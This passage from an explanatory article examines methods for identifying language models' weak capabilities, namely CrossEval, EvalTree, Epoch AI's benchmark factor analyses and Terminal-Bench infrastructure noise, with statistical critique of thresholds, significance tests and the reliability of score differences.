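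They chose Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had particularly uneven scores, and the three combinations of reasoning, image recognition and Spanish. To improve a capability, they wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before each request. GPT-4o built the instructions from CrossEval's own results, in a loop that Zhong and colleagues describe in most detail in the first version of the paper:

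1. Start with an empty list of principles.
2. Show GPT-4o one CrossEval prompt, the model's answer and the judge's evaluation.
3. Have GPT-4o add a principle, replace one, revise the list or leave it unchanged, with a limit of ten principles.
4. Repeat for all 100 prompts, then use the final list as the system prompt.

The experiment used two models, three system prompts and three combinations of capabilities, which gives 18 changes in cross-capability scores. In ten of them, one capability improved while the other declined. In nine of those ten, the cross-capability score moved in the same direction as the weaker capability.

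If the direction were a coin toss, nine or more matches out of ten would occur about 1% of the time. But the ten cases are far from independent. They share scores, image recognition is the weaker capability in all ten, and in five the combined prompts are translations of the image prompts. Averaging the changes in the two capabilities also does nearly as well, giving the right direction in eight of the ten cases, because the weaker capability usually changed more than the stronger one.

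Image recognition with reasoning is the only one of the three combinations with prompts of its own:

| Model and target of the system prompt | Change in image recognition (weaker) | Change in reasoning (stronger) | Change in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, reasoning | −0.99 | +2.85 | −3.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, image recognition | +3.71 | −1.36 | +4.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Spanish | +2.59 | −1.61 | +0.25 |
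| Gemini 1.5 Flash, reasoning | +5.69 | +3.46 | +2.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, image recognition | +6.19 | −3.34 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Spanish | +5.08 | −1.86 | +0.86 |

The top row, which Zhong and colleagues highlight, is the strongest evidence for the weakest-link pattern. Reasoning improved, but image recognition, the weaker capability, got slightly worse, and so did the combination. If the combination had followed the average of the two, it would have improved slightly. But image recognition fell by four rating steps over 100 answers, and the combination fell by more than three times as much, so the decline in image recognition can't account for all of the combination's decline.

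Zhong and colleagues don't apply their three-point threshold to these changes. If both capabilities had to move by more than three points in opposite directions, only one of the ten cases would remain, the one that doesn't fit the weakest-link pattern. With the image prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 6.19 points on image recognition and lost 3.34 on reasoning, while the combination barely changed, falling by 0.13.

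The weaker and stronger capabilities also swapped places in that case. Before the change, Gemini scored 56.81 on image recognition and 63.25 on reasoning. Afterward it scored 63.00 and 59.91, so reasoning had become the weaker one by 3.09 points. Whether the combination "followed the weaker capability" therefore depends on which capability counts as the weaker one. The lower score rose by 3.10 points, from 56.81 to 59.91, and the average rose by 1.43. Neither taking the lower score nor averaging gives the observed result, though averaging comes closer.

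Across all 18 changes, predicting that the combination changes by exactly as much as the originally weaker capability gives a typical error of 2.37 points, and predicting the average of the two capabilities' changes gives 2.35. In the 12 cases with translated prompts, the weaker capability is the better guide, with a typical error of 1.4 points compared with 2.3 for the average. In the six cases in the table, the average is better, with an error of 2.5 compared with 3.6. (Using whichever score is lower after the change, which is closer to the idea of a barrel's shortest stave, reduces 3.6 to 2.8.) So in this experiment, the weaker capability is clearly the better guide only where the combination reuses that capability's prompts.

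The system prompts also affected capabilities they weren't meant to improve. Instructions meant to improve Gemini's Spanish lowered its Spanish score by 0.99 points and raised its image score by 5.08. All three system prompts raised its image score by five to just over six points, so much of the gain probably came from something general, such as longer or better organized answers. Zhong and colleagues had tried to prevent such side effects with a manually written instruction to ignore the reasoning principles on requests that don't need reasoning.

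GPT-4o also drew the principles from the same 100 prompts that were later used to measure the improvement. Some of the principles are so specific that they probably come from individual test prompts. For example, the list for Gemini's reasoning includes a principle about proofs that use the pigeonhole principle, and a reminder about when two polynomials can be inverses of each other. Such advice would raise the reasoning score without improving reasoning in general, and it would also help with the Spanish translations of the same prompts.

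A stronger version of the experiment would build the principles from half of the prompts, measure the changes on the other half, and run each model several times. It would also include models whose reasoning is clearly worse than their image recognition, so that the weaker capability would not always be image recognition.

### The case for comparability

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues give four reasons for trusting their comparisons of scores on different capabilities. The combinations contain tasks from the capabilities they combine, the study controls the difficulty and style of the prompts, it compares only related capabilities, and the same pattern appears across 14 prompt sets and 17 models.

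Scores on a combined capability are worth comparing with scores on its component capabilities because the two are related, but that doesn't put the scores on the same scale. For example, a repository-debugging task involves coding but may be much harder than an average coding task. The comparison controls for difficulty using labels that barely separate medium prompts from hard ones.

The comparisons can't be limited to related capabilities, because the rule has to compare the two single capabilities with each other before it can call one of them weaker, and some of these pairs have little in common. General requests in Spanish and questions about pictures, for example, are about as different as any two sets in CrossEval, and they produce some of the largest gaps.

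The pattern's consistency across models is good evidence that it doesn't come from a few odd models. It is weaker evidence against a problem with the prompts, because all the models answered the same ones. Consistency across combinations is more persuasive on that point, since it would take several separate accidents to make most of the combined sets harder. But a shared cause could also make them harder, such as combined prompts having more parts.

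A calibration study of the kind Zhong and colleagues propose could have people who know both programming and logic rate coding and reasoning answers side by side, so that a 4 means the same quality in both. Their ratings would show whether a judge scores code higher than arguments of equal quality, and by how much.

Such a study would not correct for differences in prompt difficulty. If experts agree that a model's coding answers deserve a 4 and its reasoning answers a 3, the model may be worse at reasoning, or the reasoning prompts may be harder. Someone has to rate the difficulty of the prompts as well as the quality of the answers to distinguish these explanations.

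Zhou and colleagues offer a way to do that. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand a task makes, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or volume of work. The ratings run from 0 to 5 and above, and each level has the same description for every benchmark. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and people checked a sample of its ratings.

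Rating CrossEval's 1,400 prompts this way would show whether the coding-and-reasoning prompts require more reasoning than the reasoning prompts do, and whether the long-context coding prompts require more work than prompts that test either ability alone. An evaluator could then compare scores on prompts with similar demands. If models still scored lower on the combined prompts, prompt difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

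## EvalTree: finding weak capabilities with a statistical test

Zhong and colleagues chose CrossEval's capabilities in advance and wrote 100 prompts for each. EvalTree instead finds capabilities within an existing benchmark and identifies those a model is weak at. It produces a weakness profile, which is a list of short descriptions of these weak capabilities. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, presented the method in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models.

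EvalTree compares the success rate on each capability with a performance threshold (τ), not with the rate on another capability. It calls a capability weak only if the rate is significantly lower than τ. The result therefore depends on the number of questions as well as the score, which isn't true of CrossEval's three-point rule.

### Sorting the questions

The method first arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree:

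1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar phrases. It tries every number of groups from two to ten, keeps the division with the clearest separation, and then divides each group in the same way until no division separates the questions well.
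4. GPT-4o mini describes each group by summarizing the descriptions of the groups below it, starting from the bottom.

The top of the tree covers the whole benchmark, and each branch covers a narrower capability. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions in a branch about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% in one about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

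EvalTree does not use the tested model's answers in these steps. Forming the groups first helps because anyone who groups questions after seeing which ones a model failed can always find a group with a low success rate.

### Deciding that a branch is weak

For a branch with n questions, of which the model solved k, a binomial test gives the chance of solving k or fewer if the true success rate were exactly τ:

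P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · τⁱ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

The branch passes the test for weakness if this chance is below the significance level, which Zeng and colleagues set at 0.05. They leave τ to the user. With τ at 0.4, the value they chose for their training experiment, the same success rate gives different verdicts for 20 and 200 questions:

| Questions | Solved | Success rate | Chance of a result this low if the true rate is 40% | Verdict | Most the model can solve and still be weak |
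|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 25% | Not weak | 3 (15%) |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.2% | Weak | 68 (34%) |

A branch that the test doesn't flag may still be weak. If the true success rate is 30%, the test detects the weakness about 11% of the time with 20 questions and about 90% of the time with 200. A weakness profile doesn't distinguish capabilities that are good enough from those with too few questions to tell.

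The program searches the tree from the top and adds a branch to the profile if it has at least five questions, it passes the test, and each of its direct sub-branches with 20 or more questions also passes. Otherwise, the program moves down to the sub-branches. After adding a branch, it skips everything below that branch, so no question counts toward two weaknesses.

The rule about sub-branches prevents descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a branch of 200 questions divides into two halves, and the model solves 15 questions in the first half and 45 in the second, for a total of 60. The model isn't weak on the second half, so the search goes on to the first half instead of listing the whole branch.

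But the same rule can miss a weakness that is spread evenly. Suppose the 200 questions divide into ten groups of 20, with six solved in each. The branch passes the test but none of the groups does, so neither the branch nor any group enters the profile. If each group had 19 questions, with six still solved, the groups would be too small to block the branch, and it would enter the profile with 60 of 190 solved.

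The five-question minimum has no effect when τ is 0.4, because a model with 40% accuracy would still get all five questions wrong 7.8% of the time, too often for the result to be statistically significant. It would get six out of six wrong 4.7% of the time, so six wrong answers can be enough to identify a weakness.

### How Zeng and colleagues checked the method

The EvalTree paper first tested whether the weaknesses held up on new questions. It randomly split MATH into 4,000 questions for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for checking them, and did the same with 10,000 real user requests from the WildChat collection. It compared EvalTree with two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. In TextDiff, GPT-4o looks at 50 failed and 50 solved questions and suggests weaknesses. In QualEval, GPT-4o mini writes a single list of capabilities and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then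 report the capabilities with the lowest scores, without a significance test.

Models did worse on the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those identified by other methods. TextDiff, one of the other methods, listed matrices and determinants among ten weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model solved 60% of the new questions on that topic, compared with 48.70% overall.

This check can't show how many weaknesses a method misses, because nobody knows a real model's full list. Zeng and colleagues therefore invented results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses. It had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary question and, in the version with the most severe weaknesses, a 14% chance if the question involved one of them. When each method reported ten weaknesses on MATH, the scores were:

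| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is roughly the share of questions under the reported weaknesses that involve a real weakness. Recall is the share of questions involving real weaknesses that the report covers, and F1 combines the two. EvalTree missed more real weaknesses than the other methods but reported far fewer false ones.

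The third check was a training experiment. With τ at 0.4, EvalTree found nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and five in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems aimed at each model's weaknesses, along with solutions, and Zeng and colleagues trained the models on them. Average accuracy over five training runs rose from 48.70% to 52.42% on MATH and from 29.20% to 36.90% on DS-1000. The gain on MATH was 2.5 times the gain from the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general. Problems aimed at the weaknesses found by the other two methods helped less than those aimed at EvalTree's.

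This is good evidence that targeted training data can help, but weaker evidence that the significance test helps, because the three methods also group questions differently. The grouping has a large effect by itself. When Zeng and colleagues kept the test but switched to another clustering algorithm, the gain on DS-1000 fell from 7.70 points to 4.16, while the gain on MATH rose slightly. They report accuracy on the whole test sets, which doesn't show whether the targeted capabilities improved more than the others.

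### The choice of threshold

Zeng and colleagues regard weakness as relative, so they want users to choose τ. A developer might set it high to find general areas to improve, or low to find extreme failures. According to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), the software saves a separate list of weaknesses for each threshold, so users can easily see how much the choice matters.

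A fixed τ can be below one model's overall accuracy and above another's. In the training experiment, τ was 40%, which was below Llama's overall accuracy on MATH but well above DeepSeek-Coder's 29.20% on DS-1000. DeepSeek-Coder could therefore score higher on a capability than on the whole benchmark and still count as weak at it.

The obvious alternative is to use the model's own average, as *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does in a newer method that also builds a tree of capabilities. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the success rate on each group of questions and counts the group as weak if the whole interval lies below the model's average. This removes the arbitrary number and better fits the everyday meaning of a weak spot. *TIDE* also allows for a minimum difference from the average but sets it to zero, so a group with enough questions can count as weak even if the difference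 is trivial.

Neither rule shows that one capability is weaker than another. Suppose a model solves 31 of 100 questions in one branch and 32 of 100 in a second. With τ at 0.4, the first branch passes EvalTree's test and the second doesn't. But the gap between them is one point, with a standard error of 6.6 points. An evaluator who wants to call the first capability weaker than the second still has to test the gap.

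### Testing many branches

EvalTree tests every branch at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users can account for it when they choose τ.

Mislabeling by chance does limited harm because it mostly affects branches that are nearly weak, with true success rates close to τ. With τ at 0.4, a 20-question branch with a true rate of 40% passes the test for weakness 1.6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% passes 0.1% of the time.

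Lowering τ reduces false labels, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the size of the branch. If the true rate is 40%, lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts the chance of a false label from 1.6% to 0.4% for a branch of 20 questions. For a branch of 200, the chance drops from nearly 5% to almost zero, but the test also becomes much less likely to detect real weaknesses just below 40%. A standard correction such as Holm's would let the user keep the τ they care about and know the overall error rate.

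### Results from other researchers

Chen and colleagues tested EvalTree on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 1,500 questions to find weaknesses and another 1,500 to check them. In 18 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the model scored lower on EvalTree's weaknesses than its own average. The drop ranged from less than a point to more than 22 points.

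The order of the weaknesses was much less stable. The median correlation between the rankings on the two sets of questions was 0.35 for EvalTree and 0.90 for TIDE. But this comparison puts EvalTree at a disadvantage. EvalTree doesn't rank weaknesses by severity, so Chen and colleagues used the order in which the program lists them. TIDE also requires at least 100 questions per group, so its success rates are less noisy than those of EvalTree's smaller branches.

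In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger training experiment. They trained four small models separately for finance and law, using about 1,000 synthetic examples each time, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Examples based on the weaknesses EvalTree found gave a higher average score than untargeted examples from the same field in five of the eight combinations of model and field. Across all eight, the average advantage was only 0.7 points.

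Gupta and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, beat the untargeted examples in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average. It groups individual grading criteria, such as whether a legal answer cites the right statute, instead of whole questions. They credit this finer detail for the improvement over EvalTree.

CRAFT has no significance test. It considers only groups with more than 30 criteria, starts with a strict threshold for the pass rate, and relaxes the threshold until it has enough weak groups. This procedure would find "weaknesses" even in a model that was equally good at everything, though it may suit a developer who wants a fixed number of training targets. Even a group with more than 30 criteria could in principle draw most of its evidence from a handful of answers, because the finance data average 17 criteria per prompt.

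A branch can also pass the test and have a misleading description. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge how well the descriptions in a tree match the prompts below them. On 256 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, EvalTree's descriptions scored 22.6 out of 100 for faithfulness and 16.3 for how much of the important information they kept. The paper's own method, which writes longer descriptions of what pairs of similar prompts have in common, scored 41.7 and 39.1. However, the comparison made EvalTree divide every group in two, while its default setting allows up to ten groups. The binomial test checks only whether a model does badly on a certain set of questions. If the description fits those questions poorly, a developer could collect training data for the wrong capability.

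### Hard questions and faulty scoring

A success rate below τ may also mean that the questions are hard for every model, and adding more questions wouldn't rule that out. This may not matter much for choosing training data, since the model fails those questions either way, but it does matter for a claim that the model is worse at one capability than at another.

Comparing models on the same branch is one remedy. Zeng and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to rank 64 models on each branch, then looked for branches where a strong model ranked unexpectedly low. On one branch, about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B.

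GPT-4 lost votes in that branch because it refused toxic requests and voters preferred toxic answers. An automatic filter marked 19.50% of the branch's requests as toxic, compared with 4.72% overall. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters in that branch preferred it 86.84% of the time. Comparing models ruled out question difficulty as an explanation for a low score, but the score could still depend on how people judged the answers.

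Chen and colleagues argue that TIDE separates real weaknesses from uniformly hard questions because it stops dividing a group when all models fail the same questions in it. But the undivided group remains in the tree. Suppose every model solves the easy half of a benchmark and fails the hard half. TIDE favours divisions that make each model's results more consistent within groups, so it would favour dividing the questions into those halves. Every model would then score far below its average on the hard half, and the rule for single models would count that half as a weakness of each one. TIDE's rule for comparing models avoids this because it looks for groups where the models' scores differ most.

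*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) relies even more on comparisons between models. It groups questions mainly by which models fail them and gives only a small weight to what the questions are about. It doesn't test or revise EvalTree's profiles. Saban started with 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four recent models failed. He then used results from 18 models to form 25 groups, most of which mix questions from different benchmarks.

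Saban checked the groups by rebuilding them without one model, then using a small sample of questions to estimate which groups that model was worst at. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated ranking correlated at 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 questions chosen at random. With 500 questions, the two approaches were about equal, at 0.82 and 0.80. The grouping therefore seems most useful when an evaluator can use only a few questions.

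Some of the failures behind these groups look wrong, however. All four recent models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU. One of the four, GPT-5.4, solved 88.73% of the MMLU questions in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%.

Saban scored the recent models directly but took the older models' results from an archived leaderboard, so the difference probably comes from the scoring. Grouping questions by which models fail them would then make the scoring fault look like a shared weakness. Saban suspects a similar fault in a separate test on conversations, where only GPT-5.4 failed one group of 21 tasks.

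## Epoch AI's data: how much capabilities differ beyond general ability

Searching for a model's weak capabilities assumes that models have different weaknesses. If they differed only in overall ability, the same capabilities would be easy or hard for all of them, and a list of one model's weaknesses would describe the benchmarks more than the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, looks for differences in what models are weak at, using the research organisation's large collection of benchmark results.

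### One main dimension

Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. It then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

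The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. The largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A model's position on this component is therefore close to an average of all its benchmark scores, and Epoch AI calls the component general capability.

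Other studies find an even larger first dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that it accounts for almost 70% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds 79.4% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations.

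Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. When Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop is −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain.

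### What the second dimension separates

To tell real components from noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
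| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Models that score high on this component are better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than is typical for their general ability. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The component does not measure overall quality, since GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini are both among the bottom five.

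This is weak evidence on its own. The component barely passes the comparison with random data, and estimating missing scores from similar models tends to exaggerate existing similarities between models. Other studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The same kind of comparison with random data supports up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* but only one in the data of Zhu, who notes that the number depends partly on the counting rule.

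Zhu therefore tested prediction by holding out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools, a model's average score on the others explained 77.1% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was statistically significant overall and on three of the four benchmarks. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though those methods were generally less accurate. A single number thus accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and the small remainder appears to contain some real information.

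### A leader with a relative weakness

A relative weakness is a capability on which a model does worse than its general ability would lead one to expect. A model can lead on every benchmark and still have one, as in this invented example:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 58 | 70 |
| Model B | 62 | 66 | 40 | 56 |
| Model C | 53 | 57 | 34 | 48 |
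| Average of the three | 65 | 65 | 44 | 58 |
| Expected for A | 77 | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| A's score minus expected score | +3 | −5 | +2 | 0 |

Model A averages 12 points more than the group, so its expected score on each benchmark is the group's average on that benchmark plus 12. A scores two points above expectation on images and five points below it on mathematics, though it still has the highest mathematics score of the three models. Under a three-point rule, images would count as A's weaker capability, because its images score is its lowest and is 14 points below its mathematics score, but all three models score low on images.

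This avoids CrossEval's problem that prompts may be harder for one capability than for another, but it makes the answer depend on which other models are in the group. Suppose we replace B with a model that scored 62 on coding, 48 on mathematics and 49 on images. A's differences become +2, 0 and −2, so images is now its relative weakness, even though its own scores are the same.

The two definitions suit different decisions. Someone judging whether A can read charts reliably needs its score of 58, while someone choosing between A and B for mathematics needs to know that A leads by only six points there, compared with 18 on the other two benchmarks.

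Subtracting points works badly near the ends of a scale, because two models that both score close to 100% can differ a lot in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for each model, avoids this with a curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

predicted score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

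Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adapts the index to single subjects. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in one subject, such as mathematics. A Math-ECI of 160 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. If its own general ECI is 155, mathematics is a relative strength. The general index includes the mathematics benchmarks, so the five-point difference somewhat understates the contrast between mathematics and everything else.

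A recent case resembles Model A. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI at the time, 166, and a record Math-ECI of 170. Its software engineering score was 164, two points below its general ECI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but scored 167 on software engineering.

Differences of two or three points on this scale need the same caution as in CrossEval. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each domain score and requires at least two benchmarks per domain, because a score from one benchmark would be too noisy.

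### Why gaps are less reliable than scores

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in people's test scores. They call the share of the variation in a score that reflects true differences, and not noise, its reliability. For two equally variable scores with reliabilities r₁₁ and r₂₂ and a correlation of r₁₂, the reliability of the difference between them is

((r₁₁ + r₂₂)/2 − r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂).

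If both scores have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Half of the variation in the difference is therefore noise, compared with a tenth of the variation in each score.

The reason is that general ability cancels in the subtraction and noise doesn't. The next table splits the variance of each score into three parts, for a group of models that differ widely in general ability and for a group that differs less:

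| | Wide range of models | Narrow range of models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from general ability | 8 | 2 |
| Variance from the specific capability | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from noise | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability of each score | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of the difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding very weak and very strong models to a leaderboard makes each score look more reliable, but it doesn't make the differences between a single model's scores more reliable. High reliability on a coding test and on a reasoning test therefore doesn't show that an evaluator can tell whether a model is better at coding or reasoning.

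With a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of a model's true difference between two capabilities is halfway between its measured difference and the group's average. If models are on average equally good at both capabilities and one model scores six points higher on the first, it should score about three points higher on the first when tested with new questions.

The correlations that Epoch AI reports allow a rough estimate of how reliable score differences between real benchmarks are. If each benchmark had a reliability of 0.9, the difference between two benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.69 if they came from different categories and about 0.52 if they came from the same one. Longer tests can make the difference much more reliable. With a correlation of 0.8, raising both benchmarks' reliabilities from 0.9 to 0.97 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.5 to 0.85.

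If ratings have a standard deviation of one step, chance alone could produce CrossEval's gaps between coding and reasoning, and the reliability of those gaps would be close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.8 steps, it would be about 0.3. Both reliability estimates may be too low, because prompts that are hard for every model add to the assumed noise without changing how the models compare.

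Such low values occur in practice. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports on a task in which people name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. Average reaction times in each condition had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but the differences between conditions, which the task is meant to measure, had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25.

Mohiyeddini (2026) criticizes difference scores in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, but accepts that they can be reliable when both scores are precise and the true differences are large compared with the noise. He adds that most studies that use them report neither the reliabilities of the two scores nor the correlation between them, so readers can't check whether the differences are reliable.

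Whether 0.5 is enough depends on the use. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, cite 0.5 as the usual minimum for interpreting a person's profile of strengths and weaknesses. For decisions about individuals based on a single score, they cite recommendations of 0.8 or even 0.9. A developer about to spend a training budget on one model's apparent weakness has reason to prefer the higher figures.

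### Giving every model the same preparation

Even real relative strengths could simply reflect which abilities a developer worked on. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of that work at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

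Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much of the disagreement between benchmarks arises because some models have seen far more material like a given test than others have. They took 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions, and trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions. They then compared the scores of the resulting 1,464 models with those of the original models.

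| | Original models | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Variation on the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation on the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The rise was most striking for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74.

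Among models with no instruction training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra training also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks after it, with an average τ of 0.78. The common ranking was therefore largely there before the extra training, and was not mainly a result of that training making the models more alike. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, using a method that needs no training questions.

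If the same holds for larger models, many relative weaknesses reflect a lack of preparation that training on the task could fix. But the 86% is weaker evidence for the deep world than it appears. Each model received separate training for each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that training on one task would have improved the others. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, none of them similar to the office and computer tasks that define Claudiness.

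### Differences that remain

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential from its performance as released. Someone who uses a model without further training gets its released performance, including the effects of any uneven preparation. Some unevenness also remained after equal training. The two mathematics benchmarks agreed at 0.84, but they agreed with the other categories only at 0.66 to 0.77. This comparison rests on a single pair of benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues note that noise and incomplete training may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

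A gap that recurs across several models is better evidence than a gap in one. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and similar models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues called these patterns weak evidence that the companies had specialized.

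By May 2026, there were more generations to compare. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude had done better on software engineering than their general ECI predicted, and that recent models still did. Chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. A lasting quirk of the benchmarks could produce it, for instance if the software that runs the tests happened to suit Claude, but this is less likely because the index combines at least two benchmarks for each model.

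The weakness in mathematics has been less stable. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had Math-ECIs within one point of their general ECIs, whereas earlier models were further behind. A real relative weakness can nearly disappear within a few releases, so a developer has to measure it again for each new model.

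## Terminal-Bench: a three-point warning for a different reason

A model's score can also depend on the computers and software that run the test. This matters most for agents, which use a language model to work through a task by running commands, reading the results and trying again. Terminal-Bench, first released in 2025 by a group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, gives agents practical tasks such as debugging code or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks.

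Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, advises readers to doubt differences under three percentage points on leaderboards for coding agents. CrossEval uses the same number to decide when one capability counts as stronger, but Anthropic derived its threshold from measurements and uses it to identify doubtful differences.

### One model under six resource limits

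Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processor limits to no limits at all. The Claude model, the agent software and the tasks stayed the same.

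| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Rise in success rate over strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

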